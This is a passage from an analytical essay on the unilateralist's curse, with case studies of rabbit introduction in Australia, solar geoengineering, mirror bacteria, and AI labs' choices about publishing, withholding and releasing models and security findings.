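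Alves and colleagues found genetic evidence that Austin's rabbits started the invasion, as popular history held, although another genetic study had recently argued that Australia's rabbits came from several introductions. They compared the DNA of 187 rabbits, 62 of them from mainland Australia. If changes to the landscape, such as new pasture and fewer predators, had set off the invasion, several of the older populations should have spread at about the same time. But 57 of the 62 belonged to one closely related group that stretched across the continent, and the other five came from Sydney and a park nearby. The group's genetic diversity fell with distance from Austin's estate, as it does when a few animals at the edge of a range start each new population. The group also shared rare variants with rabbits from the part of south-west England where Austin's family had caught some of his rabbits.

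The difference probably arose because earlier importers had mostly shipped domestic rabbits, which were easier to get and transport. Austin wanted wild ones. By one family account, his relatives found only six, which they took half-grown from their nests, and bought seven more from villagers. The animals probably bred on the 80-day voyage. Alves and colleagues think the wild ancestry helped the offspring survive in the bush. This explanation is less certain than the finding of a single origin, but rabbits in Tasmania and New Zealand also became pests only around the time wild stock arrived.

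The study shows that Austin's release caused the invasion, but not how long Australia would have avoided one without it. Colonists brought wild British rabbits directly to New Zealand, apparently within a few years of Austin's shipment, and somebody released British rabbits near Sydney, possibly later. Another Australian landowner who missed hunting would very likely have sent for some. Ignorance of a harm therefore lets one person cause it unopposed, but it leaves others equally free to do so, and one of them might have caused it if he hadn't.

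Austin wanted something to shoot, so his case is evidence of what one person's error can do, but not much evidence about altruism. The error wasn't foolish, because none of the 27 releases (30 per cent of 90 importations) had led to an invasion. Someone with no other information could use a standard rule of thumb, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, to estimate a one in 29 chance that the next release would lead to one. The rule treats all rabbits as alike, but the difference between them turned out to be important. Colonial land management let people introduce species "with impunity", according to *The Changing Legal Status of Cats in Australia*.

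### The free driver

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the planet. The most discussed method is to put tiny particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanoes do. The possible harms are well known, but their size is uncertain. Lazard (2026) reports in *Planetary Power* that climate models consistently show this could start to lower the average temperature within months, but give conflicting results on whether rainfall in some regions would increase or decrease.

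It would also be cheap. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites an estimate of about $8 billion a year and concludes that almost any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone. Cutting emissions is expensive, so countries are tempted to be free riders and leave the cost to others. Cooling has the opposite problem, which Weitzman calls the free driver. Suppose that each of n countries has a preferred amount of cooling, x, and that any country can add cooling but none can easily remove it. The amount the world gets, y, is then whatever the keenest country wants:

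y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Weitzman assumes that a country that gets too much cooling suffers a loss of λ(y − x), and one that gets too little suffers (1 − λ)(x − y). If too much is worse than too little, λ is above one half. Take five countries with equal populations that want 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units, and let λ be 0.75, so that a unit too much hurts three times as much as a unit too little. Adding up the five countries' losses gives:

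| Amount of cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 2 units (the least harmful amount) | 3.5 |
| 10 units (the free driver's choice) | 22.5 |

In this example, the free driver leaves the world much worse off than if nobody had acted. But if the five countries wanted 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 units, the loss would be smaller with the free driver (7.5) than with no cooling (10).

Weitzman proved that a voting rule would produce the least harmful amount. Raising the level would require a share λ of the votes, here 75%, and lowering it would require 1 − λ, or 25%. In the first example, at 2 units, 60% of voters want more and 20% want less, so neither side has enough votes to change the level. The proof assumes that λ is the same for every country, and the rule works only if countries obey the vote. Weitzman thought the proposal was almost surely naive.

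Unlike the people in the unilateralist's curse, Weitzman's countries make no mistakes; they want different things. A free driver could mean well, for example a government that puts the victims of heatwaves first, but other countries would still be right to complain about their lost rain.

The model also leaves out time. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth by about half a degree, but only for a year or two. A free driver would have to keep its aircraft flying year after year while other governments threatened it, bargained with it or paid it to stop. That makes a decision to start cooling much easier to reverse than a release of rabbits, at least early on. After decades of cooling, an abrupt halt could do great harm, because the warming that the particles had offset would then happen quickly.

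### Two men and some balloons

Weitzman was writing about countries, but the best-known people to have tried this are two Americans, Luke Iseman and Andrew Song. Iseman got the idea from a science fiction novel in which a billionaire cools the planet, according to Michigan Public (2024). In 2022 they founded Make Sunsets, which fills weather balloons with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, the company has launched more than 160 balloons since February 2023, carrying over 140 kilograms of the gas in total, and has had more than 870 buyers.

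Make Sunsets claims that each gram it releases offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so even if the claim is right, everything the company has released would offset the warming from about two minutes of emissions for one year.

The political effects were larger. After the company launched balloons in Mexico in 2022, the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit outdoor solar geoengineering experiments, a ban that would also affect scientists who had done nothing wrong. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded details of the launches, including where they took place and where the gas came from. Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* quotes Iseman calling this "a little surprising and scary".

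Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, count 133 bills in 38 US states since 2023 that aimed to prohibit solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have passed bans. Florida made some of these activities a felony, with fines of up to $100,000, although nobody had ever tried them there. Hester and Segall trace part of the pressure for bans to a conspiracy theory, which about a tenth of Americans believe, that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals. The balloons therefore don't explain all of this legislation, and Mexico is a clearer case of two people provoking a government.

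Make Sunsets has also tried to spread its method. Chalmin reports that it now lets anyone use its patented technique without paying royalties. This probably makes little difference, because cooling the planet takes billions of dollars and aircraft or something like them, and filling a balloon was already easy by comparison. The company had $527,318 in cash in December 2026, enough for about 35 minutes of cooling at $8 billion a year.

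It is unclear whether this counts as altruism, since the company has venture capital investors and sells a product. The business has done poorly, however. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets* (2026) reports that the company had its first profitable month in October 2026, with a surplus of $6,813, and that revenue then fell by about two thirds. Song had moved to an advisory role in February. Green Prophet found no public federal order to shut the company down.

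### A company that wants governments as customers

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company that three physicists founded in 2023, may matter more. It has raised $75 million, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), and is developing its own reflective particle, a way to spread it from aircraft and a system to monitor the results. It hopes to sell these to governments, so it doesn't plan to be the free driver itself. But it is developing the parts that a free driver would lack, which could enable some government to act sooner.

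Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told Josh Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, that it would be "irresponsible not to do the work now", because governments may need the technology within a decade and should not have to use it untested. He could be right. A government that panics in a heatwave may spray whatever is available, and a well-studied particle would then be better than a badly studied one. But he would also profit from the sale, and for a long time outsiders couldn't check his claims about safety. The company published principles on transparency but kept the particle secret until it had a patent, as Clubic complained in *Cette startup à 60 millions de dollars veut bloquer le soleil*. It revealed the particle in May 2026, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026).

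In March 2026 Stardust was planning its first outdoor experiments for as early as April. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that Douglas MacMartin, a researcher at Cornell University, was among those who thought it was moving much too fast. Few rules restrict it. The UN Convention on Biological Diversity amounts to a moratorium on large-scale use but doesn't explicitly prohibit small commercial tests. Governments have twice proposed resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. American law requires people who modify the weather to report it to a federal agency, but Hester and Segall point out that the agency can't forbid anything. They would prefer states to issue permits, so that officials could stop a large release without stopping a laboratory study.

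Opponents have had more success against researchers. In 2024, residents of Alameda, California, objected that nobody had consulted them about an experiment that sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier, and the experiment soon ended. A planned test in Sweden was cancelled in 2021 after opposition from the Indigenous Saami people and others. Experiments that need a city's ship or a host country's goodwill are easier to stop than a man with a tank of gas and a balloon, who needs little from anyone. Public opposition may therefore remove the more careful people from the field and leave those who care least what others think.

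Official opinion may now be moving the other way. Hiar (2026), in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, cites two former government insiders who say that American and European policymakers are considering the technology but won't yet admit it publicly. If governments go ahead, it will probably be because of the heat, and it would be hard to argue that 160 balloons changed their decision.

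### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but some biologists used to think it an attractive goal, partly because viruses couldn't infect the cells, so they might be useful for manufacturing drugs.

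Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working towards a mirror cell but gave it up after looking closely at the risks. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists as well as people who build cells.

The scientists reasoned that immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, and that the enzymes these systems use to cut up proteins would probably not work on mirror-image ones. The viruses and microscopic predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would mostly fail to control mirror bacteria too. A mirror bacterium could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, and engineers might give it the ability to use others. If it could grow outside the laboratory, it might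 infect people, animals and plants, and nobody could recall it. The scientists recommended that nobody make one and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They thought the first one was at least a decade away and would be very expensive to make.

Adamala gave up a line of research she had chosen for herself. Most of the others behind the warning gave up less, because few of them had been trying to build a mirror cell. They also didn't ask anyone to stop making individual mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. People agree more easily to give up a technology when nobody has it yet and no company is selling it.

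A public warning could have given somebody the idea. Four of the people who signed it, Tom Inglesby, David Relman, Drew Endy and Kevin Esvelt, had faced the same problem over horsepox. But staying silent would have kept less secret in this case, because *Wired* had run an article in 2010 about the possibility that mirror cells could kill everyone, and biologists were publicly discussing how to build them.

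The earlier timing model gives a rough idea of what the warning had to achieve. Suppose that, once the technology is ready, ten well-meaning laboratories would each have a 1% chance per year of making a mirror bacterium, and that one in ten of these bacteria would escape, causing about one disaster per century. If the warning persuades nine of the laboratories to stop, the risk falls by nine tenths. The warning would still do more harm than good if it also inspired malicious people who succeeded more often than about once in 110 years. These numbers are invented, but they show that persuading many scientists may not be enough if the warning attracts even a few capable attackers. The best reason to think it won't is that an attacker would need years of work at the frontier of biology, and there are easier ways to hurt people, most of which wouldn't also threaten the attacker.

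Silence would also have left the next researcher to discover the problem alone, or to miss it, as Adamala might have done. She was in a better position than Austin in this respect, because the warning reached other laboratories before any of them could make the mistake. Austin could not have learned from his predecessors, since nothing had gone wrong for them.

Others have taken up the warning, though mostly as advice. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what to restrict, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. The American policy of July 2026 on dangerous biological research might also cover mirror bacteria, at least in federally funded work.

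Some scientists object that the danger is speculative, that a mirror bacterium might starve because the nutrients around it would have the wrong handedness, and that talk of bans could frighten funders away from useful drugs. The first two objections could be right, but testing them by experiment would require making the bacterium. The third depends on what a ban would cover. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make drugs much more cheaply, but it is also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. If a rule forbade only the finished bacterium, laboratories could complete nearly every earlier step, each for a good reason, and the last step would then be easy.

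## Artificial intelligence: well-meaning developers in a commercial race

Unlike mirror bacteria, artificial intelligence is already a product that many companies sell, and people disagree about whether it is very dangerous. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI behave as intended, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that President Trump had called talk of such risks a "hoax".

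The unilateralist's curse predicts that someone will go ahead when estimates differ this much. But some of the AI developers who went ahead were among the most worried. They thought the technology would be safer if they built it than if someone else did, and they mostly built it inside companies that also had to make money.

### How GPT-3 spread

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict text and can then write or answer questions. Ben Cottier studied how such models spread in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. No one shared an equally good model with outsiders until 23 months after the paper, when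 Meta made OPT-175B available to researchers who applied for it.

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier thinks they hadn't realised how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve as they get bigger. They learned this from OpenAI's paper. Other developers mainly lacked computing power. He estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million two years later, when chips and software were better. Publishing the idea therefore helped a few rich laboratories almost immediately, but helped most other people only slowly.

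The 7 and 23 months show how fast GPT-3 spread after OpenAI published, but we also need to know what would have happened if it hadn't. Cottier estimated that someone else would have found either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it about six months later, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between one and 18 months. (Scaling laws are formulas for how much a model improves with more data and computing power.)

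His evidence included a calculation of how surprising GPT-3 was. On the average trend, developers wouldn't have used that much computing power to train a model until June 2022, 25 months after the paper. But the largest models are often about ten times above the trend, and allowing for that brought the date forward to July 2020, only two months after the paper. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other developers in this direction about a year early. Cottier gave these three figures weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

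0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

So GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than people would have expected. This result depends heavily on the weights, since the separate figures range from two to 25 months. His final estimate of six months relies more on judgment. It is lower partly because Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told him that colleagues had started building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, though GPT-3 gave them an extra push.

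Cottier also guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work by six months. Without that help, DeepMind would have finished Gopher about 13 months after OpenAI's paper instead of seven. His two guesses are therefore consistent only if another group would have built a comparable model before DeepMind, or if someone would have found the scaling laws well before building such a model.

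He estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine. Both delays seemed partly intended to keep a powerful model from spreading. His best guess was that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before its paper came out, and he allowed three of those months for testing and writing. Gopher finished training in December 2020, a year before its paper came out, so the same allowance leaves nine months. The allowance is also uncertain. Meta took four months to get from the end of training to a paper, and if OpenAI needed that long, it held back the GPT-3 paper for only three.

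An OpenAI employee said of the delay that "it's months, it doesn't really count", and described the strain of waiting when a rival might publish first. By Cottier's figures, the paper could have come out in January 2020, and nobody else would have caught up until about November. OpenAI therefore kept the work secret for four of the roughly ten months it could have.

Cottier warns that many of his figures could be wrong by a large factor, that his cases all come from one narrow part of AI, and that many of his conclusions rest more on reasoning and intuition than on hard evidence. He also did most of the research before ChatGPT made language models an enormous business in late 2022. His study is useful as history, but the delays could be quite different now that many more companies are trying to build the same thing.

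### Developers who held back

OpenAI had already tried withholding GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. In February 2019 it released only a small version of the model because it feared that people would use the full version to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It called this "an experiment" and said it wasn't sure the decision was right, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019).

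Other people could build similar models. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, trained one but followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for its colleagues there, even though it thought they were exaggerating the risk. Connor Leahy, a programmer with little experience of such systems, spent about two weeks building a copy. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI, persuaded him that releasing it would set a bad precedent. AI21 Labs and Leahy both followed something like the principle of conformity. But that August two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy, and in November OpenAI released the full model.

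One release was enough to undo everyone else's restraint, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. However, the students may have been right that the danger was small, since GPT-2 did little obvious harm and soon looked primitive.

In July 2020, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 and give it away. In EleutherAI's *why release a large language model*, they argued that safety researchers needed to look inside large models, which hardly anyone outside the big companies could do. GPT-3 already existed and hadn't caused a catastrophe, so they thought another model of that size probably wouldn't either. They also thought that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened as soon as OpenAI published the paper, because it showed well-funded groups how simple such a model was to build. But they said they wouldn't release a model of unprecedented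 size, because nobody could know what it might do.

The argument about replaceability is fairly careful. The 99% is a guess, but Cottier's finding that publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up similar models gives it some support. The argument about who would use the model is weaker. EleutherAI assumed that the most dangerous 1% of people would do nearly all the harm and could get the technology anyway. That may be true of governments running propaganda campaigns, but a lone fraudster couldn't have spent $6 million on computing and would gain more from a free download.

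In February 2022 the group released a model with 20 billion parameters, then the largest that anyone could freely download. One member said they stopped at that size partly to avoid speeding up AI. Three months later Meta released OPT-175B, which was almost nine times as large.

It is unclear how much of this was restraint. Sid Black, another founder, told Cottier that the group had run short of computing power and could probably have matched GPT-3 if CoreWeave, which was lending it chips, had offered more. Cottier doubted that the group could have done so even with more chips. If he was right, it gave up little by stopping. Meta's release suggests that any resulting delay lasted a few months at most.

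Withholding models had also given others a reason to release them. Meta's researchers complained that restricted access made it harder to study the models' flaws. BigScience, an international project using a French public supercomputer, released a large model called BLOOM in 2022 with the explicit aim of widening access. In terms of the earlier timing model, OpenAI's caution may have raised the rate at which others acted.

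### Whether safety-minded founders sped up the race

DeepMind's founders included Shane Legg, who had long worried that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. After Google bought the company, Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, largely because he feared what Google's leaders might do with the technology. In 2021 some staff left OpenAI over its direction, including how it released and sold its models, and founded Anthropic, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains. In 2023 Musk founded xAI. People who feared one developer kept starting another, as we would expect if each founder felt something like Tan's saviour premium.

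There is some evidence that these people sped up the technology. Several of Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had co-written the GPT-3 paper at OpenAI, which may have brought Google's and DeepMind's work forward by six months. DeepMind also began its own work on larger language models partly for safety reasons. Irving told Cottier that his colleagues wanted the models for research into keeping AI under human control.

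Critics think the same thing is happening now with higher stakes. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement and a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

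The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They call this a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They also accuse the company of weakening its promises. A 2023 policy might have required Anthropic to stop developing a dangerous model even if its rivals kept going, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* adds that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude models helps to build the next.

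These facts show that Anthropic is racing, but not how much later the technology would have arrived without the company. The signers also disagree about what should happen instead. Some want to slow AI down, while Guillaume Verdon wants it to develop faster. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed.

Anthropic defends its work by arguing that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. The company called this a "calculated bet". An online commenter, kouteiheika, quoted that passage to mock it, and thought the real danger was that the rich and powerful would keep the technology for themselves.

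Some evidence supports Anthropic's low opinion of other developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades for safety to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The institute is unlikely to favour Anthropic, because its co-founder Max Tegmark signed the statement against the company.

But a company could easily be right that it is more careful than its rivals and still make a catastrophe more likely, because its work may also make powerful AI arrive sooner. Suppose that powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives on schedule, that each extra year of preparation would lower this by three percentage points, and that having a careful company at the frontier would lower it by two. The careful company then does more harm than good if it makes the technology arrive more than eight months sooner. These numbers are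 invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Anthropic has sometimes tried not to speed up AI development. It says it had a working version of Claude in 2022 and kept it private, partly to avoid adding to the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the boom anyway. As with EleutherAI, holding back may have gained only a few months.

People who doubt that developers are trapped in a race have proposed a test. If companies really wanted everyone to slow down, they would campaign for rules that bind everyone, even while moving as fast as they could themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the industry slow down together, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. That September, the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown, and OpenAI said it had paused training its most advanced models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

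This is some evidence that they are sincere, but they give up little by supporting a slowdown if none follows. Experts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article thought that talk of danger might also attract investors and help the companies shape the rules. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stricter oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed the company closely, accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough, which is probably fair.

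The founders probably affected the pace of AI development most before about 2021, when few people believed that making language models bigger would work so well. They had less competition then, so others were less likely to do the same work if they didn't. By 2026 Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies were spending heavily on the same idea, and losing one developer would probably have delayed progress much less. Anthropic's current argument for staying at the frontier is therefore stronger than the argument for publishing the GPT-3 paper was in 2020.

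It has also become harder to call any of these companies altruistic. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a public mission, and an independent trust can choose most of its board. These arrangements may protect the founders' original aims, but investors who paid that much will expect a return.

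### Who releases open weights, and why

A company that sells access to a model can refuse dangerous requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model. If it releases the weights (the model's parameters), anyone can keep a copy for good, run it and remove its safeguards. An open-weights release is therefore as hard to undo as publishing the sequence of a virus.

Outsiders waited nearly two years after GPT-3 for the weights of an equally good model. By 2026 the best open-weights models were Chinese and lagged the best public closed models by months. Chinese developers had also come close to the frontier on some tests. In July Kimi K3, from a Chinese company that had released the weights of earlier models, scored 57 on a general index of ability. That was one point above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and three below its Claude Fable 5, which was about a month old. Mowshowitz suspected in *AI #177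 Part 2* that the score overstated K3's ability. Comparisons with public models also understate the gap, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

Few of the developers that have recently released open models resemble EleutherAI's volunteers. These developers include Google, which released Gemma 4 in April 2026, Mistral, and several Chinese companies. Developers that trail their competitors have good commercial reasons to give models away, since free weights attract users who might otherwise pay the leader. Chinese companies also have political encouragement, as Xi Jinping spoke in favour of openness in July 2026. EleutherAI still exists, but now concentrates on studying how open models work and how to make them safe.

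Some of these companies also give public-spirited reasons. When the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last for safety, the company replied that the method penalised open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral argued that its customers can add whatever safeguards they need, and that it is risky to let "a handful of companies" decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. The staff of *The Progressive* made a similar argument about nuclear secrets. Mistral may well believe its argument, but it would have a commercial reason to make it either way.

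Altruists therefore seem to be a minor source of open weights today. They mattered more in 2021 and 2022, when a volunteer group could still release the largest open model. As training became more expensive, companies with other motives became the main source.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. The model had found serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #163*. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before criminals got hold of a similar model.

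This approach avoids some of the problems with both publication and secrecy. Unlike the botulinum researchers, Anthropic shared what it withheld from the public with people who could fix the problem. But by announcing what the model could do, it also showed every rival that such capabilities were possible, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

How long the head start lasted depends on what counts as matching Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #172* that Anthropic itself released Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards, in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became widely available in July, three months after Mythos Preview. Its Sol version scored one point below Fable 5 on the general index, but that doesn't show that it was equally good at breaking into computers. The research group Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though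 it was less sure how much better the model was at finding them.

Mowshowitz writes in *AI #193* that by early November, also about seven months after Mythos Preview, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could break into the Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 may still have been well behind, because breaking into one browser is a much smaller feat than finding serious flaws in all of them. The evidence suggests that Anthropic's restraint gave defenders several extra months, perhaps more for the hardest kinds of attack.

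A delay of several months can be valuable if defenders use it to repair flaws. Suppose they know of 1,000 serious flaws and repair half of those remaining each month. After three months 125 would be left, and after seven months about eight. But many people are slow to install repairs, so attackers could keep using some flaws long after a fix was available. The delay also doesn't help with flaws that defenders fail to find.

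Anthropic made the April decision itself, but American companies soon had less freedom. The US government restricted Fable 5 in June and lifted the restrictions by early July. Mowshowitz, in *AI #176 Part 2*, quotes a report that the White House was using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models, and GPT-5.6 came out only after a delay. Government intervention makes it harder for one optimistic American company to decide for everybody, but it doesn't stop a Chinese company from releasing a similar model.

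### The cryptography findings

In late 2026, AI companies faced the same problem with discoveries their models had made. In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its results on lattice problems, the mathematical puzzles behind some new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The new method turned out to pose no practical threat because it was faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

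The secret still began to leak on November 29, when Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a scrambled version of the main paper's title. By the next morning somebody had unscrambled it. Anthropic released the papers that evening, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) wished that everyone had waited patiently instead of speculating. It is unclear whether the leak changed the publication date, but one person was able to weaken an arrangement that required everyone who knew to keep quiet.

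The companies were also withholding more serious findings. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new standards. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They wouldn't publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

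The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and protects American secrets, asked the companies to pause this research. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), published the day before the companies' statement. She favoured careful disclosure, but thought nobody could assume that such discoveries would stay in one country or a few laboratories. She argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

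The companies' experience supports her, since two of them found such weaknesses separately. It is limited evidence about everyone else, because both have unusually powerful models and neither has said whether the weaknesses were the same. But only a few other groups would be needed to make a similar discovery likely. If five groups each had an independent 20% chance per year of making one, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did so within a year and 89% within two.

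Goldwasser's argument is mainly a reason to keep looking for weaknesses, and doesn't show that the companies should publish a method of attack as soon as they find one. If others will probably find the method within a couple of years, withholding it helps only if people replace the vulnerable systems before then. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, but many hospitals, banks and governments may take longer. To persuade them to hurry, the companies had to reveal that weaknesses exist, so attackers also learn that the search is worthwhile.

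Even a quick move to the new standards wouldn't protect encrypted messages that a spy agency has already recorded, because the agency can store them until it learns how to read them. For those messages, withholding the method only postpones the damage, though some of the secrets may no longer matter by then.

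## When to hold back, and how

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government before announcing the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. A lone scientist with a dangerous result may have no obvious authority to consult, or may consult several and get different answers. She then has to decide how much her own opinion should count.

Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity applies to people who are acting for the common good and who could each take or block a step alone. Each should become less likely to do so, by just enough that if everybody followed the same policy, the group would on average take neither too many steps nor too few. To achieve this, people can share their information and reasons in the hope of agreeing, adjust their own estimates to allow for error, or keep their opinions but let somebody else decide what they do. Bostrom and colleagues sum up the last approach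 as "comply in action, defy in thought".

### Talking, adjusting and deferring

Talking to others can reveal a danger that one person has missed. In the early 1970s a graduate student mentioned that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. According to *Bioinfohazards*, by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, another scientist then reminded her supervisor that this virus could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, which the laboratory hadn't fully considered.

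But the people who could act may not know about each other, and consulting them may mean disclosing the information in dispute. They may also still disagree once they all have the same facts, as experts did over bird flu. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions, but real people start from different assumptions.

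A person can adjust their own estimate without consulting others, by requiring stronger evidence before acting when more people could act. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could calculate the adjustment, though *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* is more hopeful.

They therefore focus more on rules for deferring. Under one, the tallest person who could take the step decides for everyone. This removes the curse because height is unrelated to optimism, but nobody would accept it, and the tallest person may have poor judgment. They suggest three more serious rules: follow existing laws and customs if these would prevent the curse; hold a majority vote among those who could act; or, if a vote is impossible, imagine one and follow the likely result.

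Bostrom and colleagues compared several methods in a simulation of five people. Their assumptions give these figures for a harmful step worth −1 and a good step worth +1, with the average gain for a group that faces one of each:

| | Harmful step happens | Good step missed | Gain from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on a first impression | 58% | 0.01% | 0.42 |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% | 0.68 |
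| Each uses the best individual threshold (about 1.14) | 8% | 5% | 0.87 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.94 |
| The group acts on the average of its estimates | 1% | 1% | 0.97 |

A vote does almost as well as pooling all the estimates, even though each voter says only yes or no.

The simulation left out existing institutions and the imagined vote. Institutions are hard to simulate because they vary so much. In 2003, after the mousepox paper and another on building poliovirus from scratch, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for possible misuse. The agreement had no legal force but may have helped. National laws can move the problem from individuals to countries, because the country with the highest opinion of a project is the most likely to allow it. People can also ignore a refusal. In 1997, a disease that kills rabbits began spreading through New Zealand after the government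 had turned down a request to introduce it. According to Crawford and colleagues, the authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in.

Where no suitable institution exists, people can sometimes create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

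The imagined vote is the weakest of the three rules. It would work as well as a real vote if everybody predicted the others' views correctly. But suppose good and harmful steps are equally common, and each of the five people has only their own impression to go on. Anyone who likes the step should then expect most of the others to like it too, and would go ahead. If the step is harmful, the chance that somebody takes it would still be 58%. The rule helps only people who have evidence that they are unusually optimistic, for example because colleagues had the same opportunity and kept quiet.

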